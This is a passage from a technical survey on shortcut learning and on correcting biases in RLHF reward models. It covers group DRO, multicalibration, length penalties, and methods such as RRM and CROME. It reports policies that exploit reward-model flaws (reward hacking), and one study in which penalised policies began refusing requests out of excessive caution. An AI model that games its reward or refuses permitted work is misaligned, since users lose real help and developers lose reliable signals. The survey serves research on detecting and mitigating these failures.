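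Balancing word pairs as well would remove too much of the signal. In the four-phrase dataset, the pairs carry all the information about sentiment, so if each pair appeared equally often with both labels, a model could learn nothing. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect in any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

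They also argue that many of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no other context should assume that they are. Balancing a dataset to remove that pattern would deprive the model of a sensible default. They accept that balancing can still improve generalisation by removing some shortcuts.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a position between these two. It distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter but do not determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Cat" as a sign of contradiction is an irrelevant feature, whereas deleting "not" from a sentence often changes the correct label. A model that ignored "not" would avoid the negation shortcut but could not do the task.

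### Protecting every group in a large class

A similar idea works with groups of examples instead of features. Group DRO protects a short list of groups that somebody has defined. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, protects every group in a very large class, for example all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out from the input. Nobody has to list the groups, and they may overlap. The predictions must be accurate on average within each one. For every sufficiently large group *S* in the class and every predicted probability *v*:

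| average label among members of *S* with prediction *v* − *v* | ≤ α

Here the labels are 0 or 1, and α is a small tolerance. If a model gives 200 patients a 30% risk of pneumonia, about 60 of them should have it. The proportion should also be about 30% among the older patients in that set, those from one hospital, and the older patients from that hospital. The algorithm searches for a group and a prediction level where the average label is too far from the prediction, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. It must eventually stop because each correction reduces the overall squared error.

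This can catch errors in groups that nobody thought to check, but the guarantee applies only to data like the training data. In the digit example, colour is right in 94% of the cases where it agrees with shape and in 65% of those where it disagrees. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is perfectly calibrated on every group that shape and colour can define. But it always predicts the label that colour indicates, so if colour is the shortcut and is right only 10% of the time in new data, the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

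Multicalibration requires groups that can be identified from the input alone, whereas the groups in worst-group accuracy also depend on the label. If 95 of 100 pictures with a land background show landbirds, a model that gives each picture a 5% chance of showing a waterbird is calibrated on that group but misclassifies all five waterbirds. Multicalibration requires the model to do better only if the chosen class of groups includes one that separates the birds themselves, such as pictures with webbed feet. The choice of class therefore determines which errors the method can correct.

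### Bias labels in the validation set

Some methods that train without bias labels, including JTT, still use them on validation data to choose their settings. As Zheng and colleagues say of such methods, "validation group labels are still needed to specify which biases to address."

Using group information to tune or select models remains common, and papers do not always make this clear. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the papers introducing three well-known methods, including Learning from Failure, did not say how the settings were chosen. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model. A results table in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026)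 lists JTT as using no group labels, although the reported models are those with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists JTT as needing validation labels. *BiasEdit* (2026) goes further and reports, alongside results from ordinary selection, the scores of the checkpoint that did best on the bias-conflicting test examples.

Without bias labels, the obvious criterion for choosing a model is average validation accuracy, which favours models that use the shortcut. Suppose 95% of the validation examples are bias-aligned. A model that gets 99% of those right and 40% of the rest averages 96%. A much less biased model that gets 95% and 85% right averages 94.5%, so it would not be chosen. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, found a related problem with early stopping.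 While a network unlearns a shortcut, its accuracy on bias-aligned examples drops for a while, so a rule that stops when average accuracy falls can end training just as the model is improving.

*Change is Hard*, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measured how the choice of stopping point affects worst-group accuracy. Across six representative datasets, choosing the stopping point by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available. Choosing it by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

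This simple criterion works because the neglected group often belongs to a class on which the model does badly overall. It would not help on a dataset like UrbanCars, where both types of car have the same small share of counterexamples. A model that relies on the shortcut would score well on both classes in biased validation data, so worst-class accuracy would favour the shortcut as much as average accuracy does.

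The table gives worst-group accuracy when Yang and colleagues used no bias labels in training or validation and selected models by worst-class accuracy. CRT retrains only the final layer, with equal weight on each class, and does not look for shortcuts.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 59.9% |
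| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 66.1% |

JTT is about level with ordinary training on average and worse on three of these four datasets. In Liu and colleagues' original tests, which used validation labels, it did much better than ordinary training on all four. Yang and colleagues report that going without validation labels lowered scores by less than two points on average across all methods, so other training choices probably contributed to the difference too.

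Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a harsher test, choosing settings by average validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, JTT then scored 44.5% on the worst group and ordinary training scored 44.9%. They define the *price of unawareness* as the best worst-group test accuracy among all of a method's settings, divided by the worst-group test accuracy of the setting chosen by validation accuracy. For JTT on Waterbirds, this ratio was 1.36, so one of the candidate settings reached about 60% on the worst group. The ratio somewhat overstates the value of validation labels because they pick the best setting using the test set.

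TAB has no additional settings to choose. It records the loss on every training example throughout ordinary training, splits each class into two clusters by these histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. It then trains a new model on the result. TAB reached 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, ordinary training scored 34.8% and group DRO, with training labels, scored 85.7%. Removing the need for tuning therefore helps, but TAB remains 45.7 points below group DRO on CelebA. TAB also assumes that the smaller cluster contains mostly bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, 41% of the bias-conflicting examples ended up in the smaller cluster.

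Even true bias labels may not be enough to choose settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, as might occur in medicine, and kept the shortcut in the validation data. Because very few validation examples broke the shortcut, the choice of model became unreliable.

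Developers also have to choose a method, and published rankings are a poor guide. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They recommend relying on the benchmark most similar to the developer's own problem. Their measure of similarity compares how well an ordinary model and a group-reweighted model predict examples from the worst group, so it also requires labels for the shortcut.

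### Using what is already known

If every method needs some outside knowledge, there is a good argument for using whatever reliable knowledge exists. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *General Greedy De-bias Learning* that ignoring known biases limits how well a method can do on some tasks.

Han and colleagues train a series of bias-only models, one for each known bias. Each model learns only what the earlier ones left unexplained, and the main model learns from what remains. If the bias-only models together give the correct label a probability of 95%, the main model's target for that label is only 5%. When nothing is known about the biases, a copy of the main model replaces the bias-only models, and the method depends on the same assumption as other bias-agnostic methods. Like product of experts, the method can leave the main model with too little training data, so the main model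 learns from all the data at first and shifts gradually to the hard examples.

Lee and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much knowing about the bias helps. They used bias labels on the validation data to tune every method. Some methods also used bias labels in training or were designed for a known type of bias, while others had neither advantage. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data when 1% of the training examples conflicted with the bias. In the face dataset, the task is to judge age and the shortcut is gender.

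| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best method with knowledge of the bias | Best method without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 49.9% | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Faces | 78.1% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 64.3% | 77.7% | 66.2% |

The best method that was told the bias beat the best method that wasn't by more than 11 points on Waterbirds, but by very little on the face images. On the digit images, the methods that weren't told did far better, so a good rule for finding a very easy shortcut can beat a method that is told the shortcut but uses that information poorly. These methods differ in much more than the information they use, and comparing the best of five informed methods with the best of three uninformed ones slightly favors the informed group.

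When the bias was milder, however, with 20% bias-conflicting examples, all three uninformed methods did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, by up to 12 points on the face dataset. The best of the informed methods was within about a point of ordinary training on each dataset. A developer who knows what the bias is can at least check whether it is strong enough to be worth correcting.

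## Removing one bias from a reward that a policy optimises

When developers correct a reward, the policy trained on it starts to write different responses, and a correction that worked on the developers' test responses may not work on the new ones. A classifier's examples come from other people, so removing a shortcut from the classifier does not change them.

In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises

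average score − β × divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is the language model as it was before this training. The divergence measures how far the probabilities of its responses have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β)

If β is 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, whether the point came from a better answer or from a flaw in the reward model.

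The policy also has to be reasonably likely to write responses that exploit the flaw. With the same β, a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times would need to score about 7 points more than the usual response to become as common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found an example in policies whose reward came from a checklist. In almost every run, once exploitation began, the policy quickly adopted the available bias, and the rate of biased behaviour rose by at least 40% over the next 100 training steps. The exception was a bias towards a rigid format, which the model was much worse at producing than the other patterns even when the prompt asked for it.

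### Older statements of the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called one version of this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's article of that name illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, so its programmers penalise that. Its best remaining plan is to give them cocaine. After the programmers penalise every drug, its best plan is to pay someone else to administer heroin. Each penalty rules out the current plan, but the next-best plan is very similar.

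The article gives three conditions under which this should keep happening:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so an alternative that achieves it equally well will also rank highly.
- There are too many options to check them all. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square is equivalent. With drugs this is hopeless.
- Nobody has given the system an exact definition of what is valuable. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning and needs no patches.

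All three conditions roughly describe a policy trained on a reward model. In a comment on the article, a reader addressed as Paul doubts that anyone would build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design looks doomed. Developers do use this design when they subtract a length penalty from the reward. But they also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, so it never maximises the score alone.

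*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an AI that optimises a *proxy* covering only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at the limit more of one means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

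The paper's example is a website whose goal gives equal weight to advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its users. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only the first two attributes, optimising it gives each of those 7.1 and the other two 0, so the total falls to 14.1.

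Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising any proxy that omits some of the attributes utility depends on eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the feasible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set. The condition fails if attributes can be traded one for one without limit. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10, the AI can keep increasing the first attribute at the expense of the second while utility stays at 10.

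The theorem assumes unlimited optimisation, whereas a policy with a positive β stops at some distance from the reference. It also concerns omitted values rather than rewarded shortcuts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is closer to the case of shortcuts. It constructs an example in which a small reward for an intermediate step keeps the optimal policy at that step instead of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show, however, that people can end up better off, at least in theory, if they keep updating the proxy as the world changes. Developers who correct one bias after another are doing something similar, and whether it works depends on what each correction does.

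### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point and the same β. One is optimised for the original score, and the other for the score after correction for one spurious feature. They ask whether the correction changes the true reward or the average value of any other spurious feature.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
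|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection may happen because the developers subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would improve on the original reward. It may also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, in which case no weaker correction would help. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying a range of correction strengths to tell which cause applies.

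### A worked example

Suppose responses vary in length, expressed confidence and quality, and only quality matters. In the reference policy's responses, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer responses tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5. Length and quality have a covariance of 0.2, and confidence is unrelated to quality. The reward model gives

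score = 0.6 × length + 0.4 × confidence + 1 × quality

For a linear score like this one, optimisation leaves the spread of the features alone and moves their means:

mean of a feature = (sum of its covariance with each feature × that feature's weight) / β

When β is 0.5, mean confidence under the original score is (−0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. Subtracting the length term from the score removes the −0.5 × 0.6 and raises mean confidence to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

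| Policy | Mean length | Mean confidence | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised for the original score | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.24 |
| Optimised for the corrected score | 0 | 0.8 | 2.00 |

The correction returns length to its original level, but it raises confidence by 0.6 and lowers quality by 0.24. Confidence rises even though its weight stays at 0.4, because the reward for length had been holding it down. Similarly, the alley in the UrbanCars example had been offsetting the effect of the cow.

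Changing only the two covariances that involve length produces every outcome in Lamparth and colleagues' scheme.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.24 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.24 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.24 | Harmful substitution |
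| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.24 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The example also shows that the definitions are too broad, because they count some changes as "substitution" even when the policy has not found a new flaw to exploit. Confidence rises by 0.6 whatever weight the reward gives it. If that weight were zero, the correction would move mean confidence from −0.6 back to 0, its level in the reference policy, and the definitions would still count this as a redirection onto confidence. They also count a fall in another spurious feature, which most developers would welcome.

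Real reward models are not linear. If the score also depends on the square of the length, the coefficient that developers estimate for length depends on which responses they use. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, a correction fitted on responses of typical length led to harmful substitution. When the correction was fitted on much shorter responses, the estimated coefficient changed from 1.0 to −1.4, and the result was a contaminated success.

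### What a fixed set of responses cannot reveal

Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. It holds even for scores that use the true reward of every response.

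The worked example contains most of the proof. If we keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the audit responses the same, and change only the reference policy so that length has different covariances with the other two features, every score computed from the audit stays the same. The outcomes still differ, as in the table above, because they depend on how the features vary together in the responses the policy can write.

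In Lamparth and colleagues' construction, length covaries positively with the other spurious feature, so the correction lowers that feature in the cases they label "substitution" and "contaminated success". If the covariance is negative, the correction raises the feature instead, and the proof still holds.

The theorem requires audit responses from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, developers can estimate what the optimised policy would do, without training anything, by weighting each response by exp(score / β). The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. With β at 0.5, a response that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 400 times its weight, so a handful of responses can determine the estimate.

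The theorem is thus mainly a warning about public benchmarks, which score a reward model without reference to the policy it will train. It shows that these scores can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which tested benchmark scores by training ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimising a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is therefore informative, but it is an imperfect predictor of a policy's results.

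Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves their order unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can strengthen or weaken optimisation overall without changing ranking accuracy.

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they measure the true reward and every spurious feature in the responses of both policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different reference policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

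This guarantee covers only the measured features. In Lamparth and colleagues' words, a good result certifies "no substitution within the measured panel". A developer who has not thought of a feature will neither correct for it nor include it in the panel. Measuring the true reward gives some protection, since a fall would reveal a problem even if nobody could name the cause. But developers rarely have the true reward and must use a substitute, such as accuracy on a benchmark, which can miss the damage.

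### A length penalty during training

To test for substitution in a real policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The reward was the score from the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues had searched for biases, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. Lamparth and colleagues did four runs of 600 steps at each penalty.

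They then tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The *discrimination* row in the table gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the stated probabilities don't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

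| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

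With the larger penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, in which the policy shifts from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Their explanation is that hedging makes responses longer and reward models tend to score it lower, so a policy trained to be brief drops the hedges first. This is plausible, but the experiment provides weaker evidence for it than for the loss of accuracy.

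The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from a fall in accuracy. More confident wording would not by itself make a model get more trivia questions wrong. The study also measured confidence by asking for a probability on trivia questions, whereas the reward model had scored ordinary chat responses. It did not test whether the trained policies sounded more confident in those responses, or whether the reward model rewarded that confidence.

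The penalty was also strong. The policy's responses were 192 tokens long before training and 204 after training without a penalty, so cutting about 12 tokens would have removed the effect of training on length. The smaller penalty did roughly that, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance with four runs. Only the larger penalty did clear damage, and it made responses much shorter than they were before training. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting 34 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points, about as much as Wang and colleagues found this reward model would add for invented details. If stated confidence changed because the answers were poor and not because the reward favoured the change, overcorrection describes the result better than substitution.

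The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. With the larger penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. This is below the interval without a penalty, 0.53 to 0.58, but its width shows that the runs differed a lot. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it cannot establish how common the effect is or whether it occurs in larger models.

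Sycophancy, the other feature that Lamparth and colleagues tracked, did not change significantly, though they had some reason to expect it would. They had examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. By the formula in the worked example, a penalty on length should then make a policy more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model was already too sycophantic to become much more so. Their training test also measured something different, which was whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it.

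*Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, reports the opposite relationship. A policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also came to exploit the other more, so correcting for one could reduce both. Removing one bias can therefore reduce or worsen another, depending on whether the two increase together, and this can differ between models, prompts and ways of measuring.

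There is some evidence of a similar problem in larger models. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, this rests on examples rather than a measured comparison with unpenalised policies. Excessive caution is also a flaw in the opposite direction from overconfidence, so there is no single flaw to watch for when length is penalised.

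### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing corrections for length on five reward models. The first, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal state. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts that curve from the score.

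The researchers had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, rather than training a policy. This method compares only responses to the same prompt, but many audits pool the responses to all prompts, which mixes in differences between the prompts. For example, if hard questions get long answers and low scores, length can correlate negatively with score in the pooled data even if the reward model gives the longer of any two answers to the same question a higher score.

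On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which is close to a complete success by the usual standard. But the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlation for each reward model, and the win rate of the responses selected after each correction against those selected without one. A language model judged the pairs, with an adjustment for length, and a win rate of 50% means no difference.

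| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Direction removed | Curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
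| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it did the reverse, leaving all five reward models favouring longer responses. The practical harm was mostly small. Win rates stayed within 2 points of even, and average maths accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because of a 3.6-point drop with the Allen Institute model.

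Removing the direction did better overall, with significant gains for four of the five reward models. But it also produced the largest loss in the table, on the Allen Institute model, even though it brought that model's correlation close to zero. So a better audit, using the same comparisons as selection, still did not predict whether the correction would help.

The comparison may favour the direction method somewhat. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and they ran the curve method at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. The re-test shows that a correction can pass an audit and then make the selected responses worse. But it tracked no spurious feature other than length, so it cannot distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

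### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had reported enough to establish that a mitigation had succeeded.

- **Five works** have at least one result in which the corrected reward made the policy's responses worse. For two of them, those of Fein and Huang and their colleagues, the evidence is the re-test above.
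- **Twelve works** report that the policy improved, but do not report what happened to the other spurious features.
- **Thirteen works** do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which length was balanced between preferred and rejected responses. The resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and lost 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model it started from, which looks like overcorrection. Researchers disagree about whether a second case was a failure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported that the win rate of their summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting, but described the change as not statistically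 significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the change was significant.

The twelve more favourable works include both of the early length corrections described above. Human judges preferred the responses of the policy corrected with Shen and colleagues' product-of-experts method about 57% of the time, and those responses were shorter. ODIN also did well in the paper that introduced it, but two later groups found no advantage over an uncorrected reward model. In one group's test, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so the training itself may have failed.

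The standard is strict, since it requires every other spurious feature to stay the same, and most of the 30 surveyed works came out before anyone had proposed it. Falling short of it therefore does not make a work a failure. A study with few runs could also meet the standard by being too imprecise to detect a change. The omissions still matter because they concern the features that a length correction seems most likely to disturb. Of the twelve works that report an improvement, three tracked length in the policy's responses, and one of those three also tracked refusals. None of the 30 measured confidence.

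## Reward models built to resist biases nobody listed

Because developers cannot check a policy for a shortcut they have not thought of, several groups have tried to build reward models that never learn such shortcuts. Some of their methods still need a list of biases, although the groups often describe their methods as general. DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, needs a bias label on every training pair. BiasReducer works from seven preset attributes, and Ng and colleagues tested a version of their method that needs a measurement of the bias. RRM, CROME, InfoRM and CausalRM need no list, but like other bias-agnostic methods, each assumes something about how shortcuts differ from quality.

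### Pairing responses with other prompts

A long answer is long whatever the question was, whereas a good answer is good only for a particular question. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use this difference by showing the reward model responses next to prompts they were not written for. For each prompt, they take its own two responses and four more from two other prompts, which gives 14 new pairs besides the original. They label the new pairs by rule:

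- In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and that response wins.
- In the other six, neither response belongs, and the label is a tie.

In the original data, the longer response won about 60% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the winner and the loser are each as likely to be a response that annotators chose as one they rejected, so the longer response should win about half the time. Over all nine pairs with a winner, the figure falls to about 51%. The same reasoning applies to any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features that nobody has noticed.

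Liu and colleagues state that training on this data removes any effect of such features on the preference, but the data do not guarantee it. A reward model could score every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 plus a small bonus for length. It would rank all 14 new pairs correctly and still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses, and that comparison is usually the one that matters when the model is used to train a policy. The new pairs make length less useful on average, but only an experiment can show whether a network stops using it.

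Reliance on length did fall in their experiments. They had each reward model choose pairs of better and worse responses, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reinforcement learning step. The table gives results on AlpacaEval's general instructions.

| Reward model | Average response, characters | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
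| Ordinary | 2,416 | 33.5% |
| ODIN, told about length | 1,559 | 48.3% |
| RRM without the tied pairs | 1,722 | 51.7% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 52.5% |

Although RRM's training did not specifically target length, it shortened the responses nearly as much as ODIN did. On a separate test of conversations, RRM scored 8.3 out of 10 and ODIN 8.4, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary reward model. RRM's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, though its accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

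In another test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. RRM was then less likely than an ordinary reward model to select responses with that opening. But the opening is the same for every prompt, so it is the kind of feature RRM should handle well.

Shortcuts that depend on the prompt are harder for RRM to remove. A response written for another prompt rarely agrees with this user's opinion, so the winner in the new pairs is often the response that does. RRM could therefore leave sycophancy in place or even strengthen it. The same applies to list formatting in how-to guides. Wang and colleagues found that one reward model strongly favoured lists in these guides but hardly favoured them elsewhere.

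The best evidence about biases that RRM's designers did not choose comes from a comparison in *BiasReducer*, a paper on a rival method. The researchers fine-tuned five existing reward models with an adapted version of RRM and tested them on JudgeBiasBench, which covers length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concreteness. Average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.6%, and individual models gained between 0.3 and 8.3 points. The published figures pool all seven biases, so the improvement could come mostly from familiar ones such as length.

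### Rewriting answers to change their quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, replace the list of shortcuts with a list of core features. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response.
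3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to unrelated questions and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

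The rewrites give CROME new pairs that RRM lacks, in which both answers are on topic and differ mainly in quality. But a more complete answer is usually longer, so these pairs can still teach the reward model to favour length. The tied pairs are meant to prevent this, but they pair answers with unrelated questions, and a reward model can treat on-topic and off-topic answers differently.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training on the rewrites recovers the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, which would be very useful when most of those features are unknown. However, the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature, yet they say they added the tied pairs partly because length changes with clarity.

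The main robustness test, reWordBench, comes close to a real test of unlisted biases. It applies 23 kinds of edit that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, odd punctuation and irrelevant code. CROME was not trained on any of them and was the most accurate method on 21. When a weaker, openly available model wrote the rewrites, CROME still improved on 18. The table gives average accuracy in that second experiment.

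| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 |
| CROME | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 |

CROME scored 7.9 points higher than the ordinary reward model on reWordBench and 4.5 points higher on RewardBench, so only 3.4 points of its reWordBench gain reflect a smaller loss from the edits. RRM achieved 2.8 of those points without any rewriting. The edits also test whether a reward model is stable when the wording changes, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it has learned a shortcut from its training data.

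Srivastava and colleagues used CROME to select the best of several responses, without training a policy, and had GPT-4 compare its choices with those of an ordinary reward model. CROME won 28% to 14% when choosing from four responses and 45% to 22% when choosing from 32, with ties making up the rest. They take the larger lead as evidence that CROME resists rare shortcuts, which are more likely to turn up among many responses. But CROME won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases. The lead grew because there were fewer ties, so the result doesn't show that CROME's advantage increases as selection becomes more demanding.

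### Compressing what the reward model knows

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, restricts the information available to the part of the reward model that produces the score. It turns the model's internal state into a compressed representation *z* and trains with an objective of this form:

maximise: information in *z* about the preference − λ × information in *z* about the internal state

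Compression is meant to make the model discard details that don't help predict people's preferences. But a shortcut does help predict them in the training data, so compression doesn't directly push the model to discard it.

Compression is likely to remove weak shortcuts, along with weak signs of quality, but keep strong shortcuts that take few bits to represent. In a simplified example, recording which of two responses is longer takes one bit. If the longer one wins 60% of the time, that bit provides only 0.03 bits of information about the preference, and an objective with λ = 0.1 would discard it. If the longer one wins 90% of the time, the bit provides 0.53 bits, and the same objective would keep it.

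DIR adds a specific bias to the objective:

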